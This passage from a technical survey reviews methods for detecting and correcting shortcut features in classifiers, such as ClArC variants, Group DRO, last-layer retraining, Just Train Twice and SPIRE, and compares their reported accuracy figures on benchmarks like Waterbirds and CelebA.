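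In the 2023 experiments, A-ClArC often improved the predictions without changing the attribution maps much. With an EfficientNet-B0 and inserted text as the shortcut, F1 on the poisoned test rose from 38.8% to 72.4%, while the relevance on the text went from 63.9% to 65.6%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the method encourages the model to use other strategies but doesn't directly penalise the old one. The poisoned test should count for more than the attribution maps here, because it changes the feature itself.

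P-ClArC was less dependable. On hand X-rays with the same text inserted, P-ClArC raised a VGG-16's F1 on poisoned images from 16.2% to 23.5% but lowered its F1 on original images from 82.3% to 57.2%.

### Penalising the direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, combined the two ideas in Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC). Like RRR it penalises a gradient, but in a hidden layer and along the concept direction $h$:

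$$L_{\text{RR}} = \left(\nabla_a \tilde f(a)\cdot h\right)^2.$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The product of gradient and direction is the rate at which the output changes as the activations move along $h$, and the penalty pushes this rate towards zero. The earlier layers stay frozen during fine-tuning because otherwise the feature's direction could shift and $h$ would no longer represent it.

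For a network with several classes, the method weights the outputs with a vector $m$ and adds them before it takes the gradient. If every weight is 1, a timestamp that raises one output by 1 and lowers another by 1 doesn't change the sum, so the penalty is zero. Drawing each weight at random from $-1$ and $1$ avoids this problem, since the average penalty in this example is then $1^2+1^2=2$. Setting the weight to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest applies the correction to that class only.

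Dreyer and colleagues used this last option on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after inserting timestamps into pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. A timestamp is spurious for a tench, but a model needs similar features to recognise a digital clock. P-ClArC and A-ClArC, which can't distinguish between classes, lowered accuracy on clocks and related classes. RR-ClArC and RRR, applied only to the tench class, preserved that accuracy.

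The same study compared the methods on four spurious features. The researchers brightened hand X-rays, hid a barely visible message in the least significant bits of skin images, and added the timestamps. The fourth feature was already in CelebA, where people with visible collars are less often blond. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on test images with the feature, with its accuracy on clean test images in brackets.

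| Correction | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% (78.8%) | 34.9% (76.2%) | 43.5% (68.7%) | 82.8% (93.7%) |
| RRR | 49.8% (78.8%) | 42.8% (76.7%) | 49.6% (68.6%) | 91.2% (93.7%) |
| P-ClArC | 77.4% (78.9%) | 49.0% (75.1%) | 62.6% (68.3%) | 60.8% (56.6%) |
| A-ClArC | 69.0% (77.8%) | 49.5% (75.2%) | 60.9% (67.7%) | 90.4% (93.0%) |
| RR-ClArC | 77.7% (78.8%) | 57.0% (74.3%) | 62.6% (68.5%) | 92.6% (93.6%) |

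RRR did not help with brightness, because the mask for brightness is the whole image and the penalty therefore applies to the bones as much as to the spurious feature. RR-ClArC matched or beat the other methods on every feature, though for the hidden message it recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. In some networks, it also lowers accuracy on clean images. In an EfficientNet-B0, it raised accuracy on skin images with the message from 62.9% to 75.6% but lowered it on clean ones from 84.2% to 78.7%. P-ClArC lowered the same network's accuracy on clean images to 19.7%.

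A-ClArC takes no more computing time than ordinary fine-tuning. RR-ClArC took about 20% longer for VGG-16 and RRR about 73% longer, because RRR has to backpropagate the gradient all the way to the pixels.

All three ClArC methods depend on the direction. Dreyer and colleagues tested this by adding a feature to images and comparing the average change in activations with each computed direction. For VGG-16, the cosine similarity (1 for a perfect match) was above 0.9 with the covariance-based "pattern" direction and below 0.6 with directions from linear classifiers. RR-ClArC also worked best with the pattern direction. Increasing $\lambda$ improved accuracy on images with the feature until the penalty began to damage the whole model.

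### Correcting only the affected images

P-ClArC assumes that the network represents every other feature at right angles to the one it removes. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested how closely pattern directions match the change they should represent. They inserted a green box into computer-generated pictures of birds and light reflections into skin images. In a ResNet-18, directions computed from ordinary subsets of the data, which a developer would normally have, had a cosine similarity to that change of 0.563 for the box and 0.469 for the reflections, equivalent to angles of about 56 and 62 degrees. Directions computed from pairs of images that differed only in the inserted feature were better, with similarities of 0.824 and 0.617. Even these pairs can differ in another feature, because the green box sometimes hides the bird's beak.

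Their remedy is to leave most images alone. The model first processes the image as usual, and a rule $r(x)$ then returns the set of spurious features to remove from it. If the set is empty, the prediction stands. Otherwise the later layers run again on corrected activations:

$$a' = \begin{cases} a - V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}(a-\bar z) & \text{if } r(x)\neq\emptyset,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

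The columns of $V$ are the directions of the features in $r(x)$, and $\bar z$ is now the mean over images with none of these features. With a single feature, the upper line is P-ClArC.

The simplest rule applies the correction only when the model predicts a particular class. For example, a model may recognise horses by the striped hurdles they jump over, but stripes also distinguish zebras from horses. Removing the hurdle direction only when the model predicts "horse" leaves its recognition of zebras intact. Another rule applies the correction when a classifier detects the feature. More detailed rules depend on whether the feature was relevant to the prediction, or whether the prediction belongs to a cluster that someone has marked as faulty. A doctor can also trigger the correction after looking at the explanation.

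In the band-aid example, the reactive version leaves the image without a band-aid at $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which preserves its skin tone, but still moves the image with a band-aid to $(0,\,0.5)$. The same lesion can then get a different output depending on whether a band-aid is present, which plain P-ClArC prevents. The result is worse if a band-aid goes undetected, because that image gets no correction.

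### Clean and biased accuracy in 2025

Pahde and colleagues compared these corrections again in 2025, using the black circle, timestamp and brightness they had added to their medical images. Here the biased test set contains the feature in every image, whatever its class. The table shows ResNet50's accuracy on clean images, then on biased ones. They did not apply RRR to brightness, which has no location to mask.

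| Correction | Black circle | Timestamp | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% → 28% | 97% → 62% | 81% → 44% |
| RRR, exact masks | 84% → 51% | 97% → 82% | not applied |
| RR-ClArC | 86% → 76% | 97% → 96% | 82% → 79% |
| P-ClArC | 82% → 59% | 83% → 92% | 72% → 76% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87% → 60% | 97% → 92% | 81% → 76% |

RR-ClArC nearly closed the gap for two of the features and left a gap of ten points for the circle. The reactive rule restored clean accuracy without lowering accuracy on biased images. The effect was clearest in VGG16, where plain P-ClArC reduced clean accuracy on the skin images from 85% to 42% and the reactive version kept it at 84%. But the rule can't improve the correction itself. On biased skin images, VGG16 reached 58% with plain P-ClArC and 59% with the reactive version, compared with 73% with RRR. Pahde and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the lack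 of training, because editing activations removes a strategy but gives the model no chance to learn a better one.

The automatic masks for the black circle followed only its border, but for VGG16, RRR reached 73% on biased images with both these masks and exact ones. VGG16 apparently used the circle's border, so a mask that looks poor to a person can be good enough for the correction. For ResNet50, RRR reached 51% with exact masks and 43% with automatic ones.

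Most of the corrections had little effect on the vision transformer. Before correction, its accuracy on biased images was 27% for the circle, 42% for the timestamp and 25% for brightness. RR-ClArC changed these to 31%, 42% and 31%, although the model's measured sensitivity along the concept direction had dropped to zero. The timestamp must therefore have affected the output in some way that the direction, taken from the last layer, did not capture. RRR with exact masks raised accuracy to 59% for the circle and 54% for the timestamp.

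A successful correction can also raise overall accuracy only slightly. In the electrocardiograms with inserted noise, accuracy on the biased test set rose only from 94% to 96% after correction. But the uncorrected model wrongly diagnosed a thickened heart muscle in 43% of the patients without one. RR-ClArC reduced this to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%, while RRR reduced it only to 32%.

### Choosing the layer to edit

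The best layer for a correction depends on the feature. In the 2023 loop, Pahde and colleagues tried several layers for each ClArC method and kept the one that did best on validation images. For P-ClArC in VGG-16, that layer was later for band-aids than for the inserted text. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer throughout and call the choice of layer an open question.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, choose the layer automatically and then change its weights. They need a pair of images: $\tilde x$, which contains the spurious feature, and $x$, a copy without it. A layer with weights $W$ turns its input $k$ into an output $Wk$. The edit seeks new weights for which the input from the image with the feature, $k^*$, produces the output that the clean copy would give. To protect what the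 layer has learned, it allows only changes of the form

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}, \qquad C = KK^{\top},$$

where the columns of $K$ are the inputs the layer already handles and $\Lambda$ is the vector to solve for. For any other input $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k$. If the inputs in $K$ are all at right angles to one another, this number is zero for every input except $k^*$. In practice they overlap, so some side effects remain.

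To pick the layer, the method gradually changes $\tilde x$ into $x$ and attributes the change in output, $f(x)-f(\tilde x)$, to the features of each layer. It then combines these attributions with $C^{-1}k^*$, the direction in which an edit could act, and selects the layer with the highest score. After each edit, it measures the remaining difference between the two outputs and chooses a layer again. It stops when the difference is small enough or when overall accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit, and it discards any edit that takes the drop past that limit.

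Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after adding a pattern to some images of one class. They also tested it on skin images in which coloured patches appear beside benign lesions. The table gives accuracy on images of the affected class, first without the spurious feature and then with it. A model that ignores the feature should be equally accurate on both. The two edits used one cleaned image for CIFAR-10 and ten for the skin images, while the other methods used 20.

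| Correction | CIFAR-10 | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% → 100.0% | 61.5% → 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 89.0% → 99.6% | 53.0% → 64.5% |
| P-ClArC | 16.9% → 17.1% | not reported |
| A-ClArC | 76.8% → 79.3% | 54.5% → 59.5% |
| Edit, last layer only | 96.7% → 98.9% | 60.0% → 64.5% |
| Edit, chosen layers | 94.3% → 96.2% | 61.0% → 62.5% |

With 20 cleaned images, editing the chosen layers reduced the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 to 0.1 points (94.3% and 94.4%). P-ClArC's gap is almost as small, but only because the corrected model fails on both kinds of image. For the skin images, editing the last layer reduced the gap from 26 points to 4.5, and editing the chosen layer instead reduced it to 1.5, so most of the improvement comes from the form of the edit and a smaller part from the choice of layer. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch stayed near 61%, so the correction removed the accuracy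 the model had gained from the patch but did not make it better at recognising the lesions.

### What people still have to do

The loop automates the search, the ranking of images and the masks, but Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that each step still requires an expert's time. The total time grows with the number of features and rounds.

A developer also has to set the strength of each penalty. For RR-ClArC, the best values of $\lambda$ in the 2025 experiments ranged from 10 to $5\times10^{12}$, depending on the network and the dataset, so a value that works for one model is a poor guide for another.

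Yang and colleagues' method needs far fewer images, but a person has to prepare them. For the skin images, the researchers covered each coloured patch by hand with clean skin from elsewhere in the picture. This is quick for ten images of a patch with clear edges. It is much harder when the feature spreads over the whole image or overlaps the lesion, because removing it can also alter the evidence that the model should use.

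## Correcting the model without naming the shortcut

The Berlin group's loop needs a person who can recognise the spurious feature, but many corrections don't require a name for it. To make a bird classifier rely less on the background, a developer can give more weight to training pictures in which bird and background don't match. The correction would be the same if the backgrounds were labelled "0" and "1" instead of "water" and "land". It could also work for a faint pattern of pixels that nobody could describe.

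The model's behaviour can show which pictures to choose. A model that classifies birds by background gets waterbirds on land wrong, or gets them right only by memorising them, and both can be measured. The choice need not be exact. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) replaced every Waterbirds picture their method had selected with a random picture from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The correction may also be small. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that standard training often learns the core feature but gives it too little weight. If so, a developer could repair a shortcut that nobody has noticed, without masks, concept directions or an expert's time.

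### Minimising the worst group's loss

Two corrections that start from known groups underlie most of this work. The older one is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the average loss of whichever group is worst:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

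where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Jumping from one worst group to the next can make training unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and shifts the weights gradually. At each step it draws an example from some group $g$ and updates

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y),$$

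rescaling the group weights between the two updates so that they sum to one. The numbers $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 1.1. With $\eta_q = 1$, one update for each group changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.73. With $\eta_q = 0.01$, the same shift takes a hundred updates per group.

This method can fail when a large network memorises the training pictures, because every group's loss is then close to zero and there is little basis for favouring one group over another. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited memorisation by either penalising large parameters much more strongly or stopping the training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

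| Training | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The regularization that helps Group DRO harms standard training. When regularization prevents a network from fitting every image, standard training leaves the smallest groups poorly fitted because they contribute least to the average loss.

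Small groups are also the easiest to overfit. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy on the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

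### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Waterbirds, in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the birds were on their usual background. They tested each network on ordinary test pictures and on pictures of the same birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Birds on usual background in training | Ordinary pictures | Grey background |
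|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. It had learned what a waterbird looks like, but it gave more weight to the background when one was present.

These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so some of their knowledge of birds may have come from there. The researchers also tested networks without pretraining, on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the spurious feature and a harder picture in the bottom half as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new linear classifier could still recover the core feature from their activations if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. For cars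 and trucks, this worked well only if the digit didn't match the label in some of the training images, though 1% was enough.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) relies on this result. In the notation of *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), an encoder turns the input into a list of features $z=f_{\text{enc}}(x)$, and the last layer turns $z$ into a score for each class. DFR keeps the encoder from standard training, discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small dataset $\hat D$ in which all groups are the same size:

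$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat D}\ell\big(W f_{\text{enc}}(x)+b,\;y\big)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1.$$

The last term helps the layer ignore unneeded features. Kirichenko and colleagues took $\hat D$ from the validation set, keeping every example from the smallest group and a random selection of equal size from each of the other groups. They trained the layer on ten such selections and averaged the weights.

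To see why this works, let the bird feature be $1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and the background feature $1$ for water and $-1$ for land. Suppose the old layer computes bird $+\;2\,\times$ background and predicts "waterbird" if the sum is positive. A waterbird on land scores $1-2=-1$, so it is misclassified as a landbird. In balanced data the background doesn't help predict the class, so its new weight shrinks towards zero, and the same picture gets a positive score.

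The next table compares worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" correlate with contradiction. In CivilComments, a model detects toxic comments, and toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups such as Muslims or women. "Equal groups" means standard training on a subset with equally sized groups.

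| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Equal groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not reported |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

DFR comes close to or beats Group DRO on three of the four, although it needs group labels only for the validation set and retrains only one layer. But that layer can only reweight features that reach it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

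Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit when reducing a network's reliance on texture. When shape and texture pointed to different classes, a network trained on ImageNet followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual texture raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

### Examples that an early model gets wrong

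Just Train Twice (JTT) infers which training examples need more weight from the errors of a briefly trained model. Liu and colleagues train the first model for only a limited number of passes over the data, so that it learns the easy shortcut but doesn't memorise the exceptions. The training examples it misclassifies form the error set $E$. A second model then trains on all the data, with each example in $E$ counting $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

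$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f(x),y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f(x),y).$$

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group makes up 1.2% of the training pictures but 19.1% of the error set. With $\lambda_{\text{up}}=100$, it would make up about 16% of the pictures used to train the second model.

Most of the error set comes from outside the minority groups. The rates that Liu and colleagues report imply that slightly more than half of it is waterbirds on water, their usual background. They suspect that the first model predicts "landbird" too often because only 23% of the training pictures show waterbirds. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of JTT's benefit therefore seems to come from balancing the classes, which requires no knowledge of a shortcut.

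Across the four benchmarks, JTT closed on average 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and Group DRO. In the named-shortcut loop, researchers examine the corrected model again, but frequent re-examination lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, it was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues recomputed the error set from the second model every ten passes, compared with 88.6% when they did so every fifty. They have no explanation for why a fixed error set works better.

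JTT also depends on its settings, especially on when the first model stops training. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes worked well, but stopping much earlier or later gave a less informative error set. Liu and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, below the 72.6% and 47.2% they report for standard training. A few group labels can be enough. Tuning on 119 labelled Waterbirds pictures still gave 86.9%, but tuning on half that number gave only 76.0%.

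### Examples far from the centre of their class

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, find the minority examples from their position among the features of a trained network. They use a simple model in which each example has a spurious coordinate $Ba$ and a core coordinate $y$. Both $a$ and $y$ are either $1$ or $-1$, the number $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature, and $\rho$ is the share of examples in which $a$ equals $y$. The centre of class $y$ then lies at

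$$\big((2\rho-1)By,\;y\big).$$

An example with the unusual value $a=-y$ lies nearer to the other class's centre exactly when $(2\rho-1)B^2>1$. For instance, if $\rho=0.95$ and $B=2$, the waterbirds' centre is $(1.8,\,1)$ and the landbirds' is $(-1.8,\,-1)$. A waterbird on land lies at $(-2,\,1)$, with a squared distance of 14.44 from the waterbirds' centre and 4.04 from the landbirds'.

The method splits each class into the examples nearest to their own class's centre and those nearest to another class's centre. It averages each part and takes the midpoint of the two averages, which counts both parts equally however many examples they have. For the waterbirds, the averages are $(2,\,1)$ and $(-2,\,1)$ and their midpoint is $(0,\,1)$, which cancels the background. The method then learns to rescale each feature so that the examples move towards the midpoint of their class. This shrinks the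 background coordinate and preserves the bird coordinate. Finally, it trains a new last layer on equal samples from the two parts.

Li and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, rescaling alone gave 87.9% and equal sampling alone 86.9%. When they replaced the two parts with randomly chosen examples, accuracy was 74.0%, barely above the 72.6% of standard training, so it matters how the examples are split. After standard training, the correction takes only seconds.

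Their comparison lists JTT as needing no group labels for validation, but the JTT figures come from Liu and colleagues, who tuned with such labels. JTT therefore used more supervision than the table suggests. The more serious limitation is that the method requires $(2\rho-1)B^2>1$. If the spurious feature is too weak to meet this condition, no examples cross to the other side and the method has nothing to split. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for weaker biases.

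### Features that different classes share

A landbird on water that the model calls a waterbird probably has something in common with a real waterbird on water. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, search the network's features for whatever is common to examples of different classes that receive the same prediction. They represent possible shortcuts by the columns of a matrix $A$, each a direction in feature space. For an example with features $v$, the part that lies along these directions is

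$$P_A v = A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}v.$$

Reactive P-ClArC removes the concept directions with a matrix of the same form, but it computes them from labelled images. ShortcutProbe learns them. With the network frozen, it looks for directions from which the last layer $h$ can reproduce the model's prediction $\hat y$, right or wrong:

$$\min_A\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(P_A v),\hat y)\big]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P_A v-v\rVert^2.$$

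The second term keeps the extracted part close to the original features. The method then retrains the last layer to minimise the ratio of its loss on the full features $v$ to its loss on the extracted part $P_A v$ alone. The ratio falls when the layer classifies $v$ correctly but can no longer do so from $P_A v$.

The search needs examples that the model gets wrong. Reusing the Waterbirds training pictures brought little improvement because the model had already fitted them all. Zheng and colleagues therefore used half of the validation set, divided each class into high-loss and low-loss examples, and kept the examples with the most confident predictions from both. They chose the settings by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels. In their version of the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, the spurious features are race and gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

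| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 40.6% | 60.4% |
| DFR with class labels only | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% |

JTT does worse than standard training on CelebA. The comparison may not be even, because JTT's Waterbirds result equals the one Liu and colleagues obtained with group labels for tuning, while its CelebA result equals the one they obtained without them. The effect of missing group labels is clearer for DFR, which reached 72.2% on CelebA with data balanced by class instead of by group, compared with 88.3% in the original study.

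The results do not show that ShortcutProbe found the actual shortcuts. A randomly chosen $A$ also improved the model, although the best learned $A$ improved it more. Six directions worked best on CheXpert, which has six combinations of race and gender, but that match may be a coincidence.

### Predictions that flip when the image is blurred

JTT has to stop training the first model before it memorises the exceptions, whereas Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, waits until the model has memorised them. The idea is that a network classifies most examples by a general rule but fits the exceptions one at a time, so its predictions for the exceptions change more easily. Kumar blurred each training picture with a filter about a tenth of the image wide and flagged the pictures whose predicted class changed. This takes two predictions per picture and needs no threshold.

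The flag splits each class in two, which gives four inferred groups for Waterbirds. Kumar then retrained the network from its original starting point, drawing equally often from each group. The table shows how many pictures the method flagged and the test accuracy after standard training, after training with the inferred groups, and after training with the true groups.

| Group | Training pictures | Flagged | Standard | Inferred groups | True groups |
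|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when retraining with the true groups. Of the 462 flagged pictures, only 169 belonged to a minority group. The false alarms dilute the minority groups, although Kumar argues that they do little harm because they only give extra weight to some ordinary pictures. Based on the flag rates, landbirds on water would make up about 9% of the pictures drawn in retraining and waterbirds on land about 13%, compared with 25% each with the true groups. This may explain much of the remaining gap in accuracy.

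Memorisation may not be the only reason for the flips. Blurring removes the fine detail of a bird but leaves the background colours mostly intact, so a network might rely on the background simply because it is still visible. If so, the method could fail when the shortcut is a fine detail, such as the markings on a ruler. Kumar tested one dataset with a single training run and did not vary the blur or compare the method with others, so the result is preliminary.

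### Whether the elaborate methods are needed

Critics object that these methods improve little on well-tuned standard training or simple balancing. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared state-of-the-art methods with balancing the classes and groups by dropping or reweighting examples. Balancing did as well as the specialised methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune. They found that group labels mattered more for choosing between models than for training them.

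*Change is Hard* (2023) benchmarks many such methods. In one comparison, worst-group accuracy was 50.2% with standard training, 74.5% with Group DRO, 75.3% with resampling the groups equally and 75.7% with reweighting them. Two other methods did worse than standard training. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, reached 37.4%, and invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict the label equally well everywhere, reached 34.4%.

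The case for standard training alone is weaker than that for balancing. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 57.3% in Kumar's experiment and 80.3% in Zheng and colleagues', a difference about as large as Kumar's whole improvement. The experiments had different setups, but a gain over a single baseline is clearly weak evidence on this dataset. On CelebA, however, no standard model in these studies exceeded 48%, while most of the corrections exceeded 80%.

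Simple balancing isn't always enough either. Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with sampling equally from every group, and tuned both. Equal sampling gave 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, somewhat below Group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, below both standard training's 66.4% and Group DRO's 77.7%. Training had focused on the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO keeps adjusting the group weights, so unlike fixed weights, they can respond when some groups are harder to fit.

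*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, January 2026), a more recent comparison, shows how much the tuning matters. It reports results for twelve corrections run in a common framework. One of the datasets was UrbanCars, in which the type of car correlates with both the background and a nearby object.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |
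| JTT | 74.7% | 90.9% | 72.5% |

Sarridis and colleagues attribute Group DRO's result on UrbanCars to the dataset's two spurious features, but that can't explain its poor result on Waterbirds, which has only one. The more likely reason is that they trained on Waterbirds for 100 passes with the usual weak penalty on large parameters, and they mention no stronger one for Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues had seen networks memorise the data under these conditions. JTT had a penalty 10,000 times as strong. The comparison also has no standard-training baseline, so readers can't tell which of the twelve methods improve on standard training enough to justify using them.

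Those who defend correcting a model without naming the shortcut can accept most of the objection. Balancing groups requires knowing which examples belong to each group, and the inference methods provide this information. Kumar's correction, for example, is simple balancing with inferred groups. If simple balancing is nearly as good as Group DRO, finding the right examples matters more than what the developer does with them.

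The reply is less convincing when a method needs group labels for tuning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares, including those that train without group information, use it to select the final model. Somebody must already suspect the background to label a validation set by it. Kirichenko and colleagues add that a developer who has such labels should also train on them. Tuning is even harder when groups are rare, because a validation set with two minority images, as in Delzer and Bender's test cases, is hardly enough to tell one setting from another. ShortcutProbe avoids the need for group labels by tuning with accuracy on the worst class.

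We can't tell from the inferred groups whether the feature behind them is spurious for the task. If a model for detecting enlarged hearts relied on pacemakers, JTT would tend to give extra weight to patients with an enlarged heart and no pacemaker. It would do this even if the model were used on a general ward, where relying less on the pacemaker could make it less accurate overall. On CelebA, JTT raised worst-group accuracy, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%.

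## Using generated counterexamples for both detection and mitigation

Methods that correct a model without identifying the shortcut mostly reweight existing examples, and they can't determine whether the feature behind an inferred group is spurious. Generated counterexamples could help with both problems. For the smile classifier described earlier, a person viewing the picture with the bolder watermark only has to judge whether the face is smiling, and nobody has to label the rest of the data for watermarks.

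### Hiding the people next to tennis rackets

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) presents an early method of this kind, SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair). The paper tests SPIRE on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. A classifier trained on COCO detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without people.

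SPIRE takes pictures that contain both a racket and a person, covers the people with grey boxes, and counts how often the classifier's prediction changes. The racket prediction changed 63% of the time even though the racket was still in the picture, so a user can judge the pattern to be spurious. An attribution map can miss this. In one picture, the map suggested that the classifier wasn't relying on the player, but the classifier failed to detect the racket when the player was removed and still detected one when only the racket was removed.

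Plumb and colleagues ran this test on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. Some of these pairs were uncorrelated in the data. For example, people appear in 54% of all pictures and in 54% of those with a toothbrush, but the classifier still seemed to use people to detect toothbrushes. Conversely, in controlled tests, five of 13 pairs showed little or no loss of accuracy even when the correlation was almost perfect. A large grey box could disturb a classifier for other reasons, so the researchers also compared its accuracy on unaltered pictures with and without the suspected object.

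To repair the model, SPIRE adds altered pictures to the training set until the presence of a person no longer predicts the presence of a racket. Suppose there are 200 training pictures, and half of them contain a racket.

| Picture contains | Original | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 |

SPIRE makes 40 of the 80 new racket-only pictures by hiding people behind grey boxes and 40 by pasting rackets into pictures with neither object. It makes the person-only pictures in the same way, by hiding rackets and pasting in people. Half of the pictures with a grey box then contain a racket, as do half of those with a pasted object. If SPIRE only hid people, which would be the simplest way to get more racket-only pictures, every picture with a grey box would contain a racket, and the classifier could learn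 to look for the box.

Plumb and colleagues found that SPIRE gave only a small improvement on the full COCO dataset. Average precision rose from 46.2% to 47.3% on test pictures weighted so that the spurious objects gave no advantage, and fell from 64.1% to 63.7% on the ordinary test set. The improvement was much larger on a task with one dominant shortcut, where the classifier relied on aeroplanes to tell runways from streets. Average precision on that task rose from 48.9% to 83.2% on the weighted test and fell from 95.0% to 92.8% on the ordinary one.

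The main version of SPIRE can test only objects that someone has outlined. Variants that find the object with a separate model or remove it from the network's activations still require knowing which object to look for.

### Letting the model choose what to change

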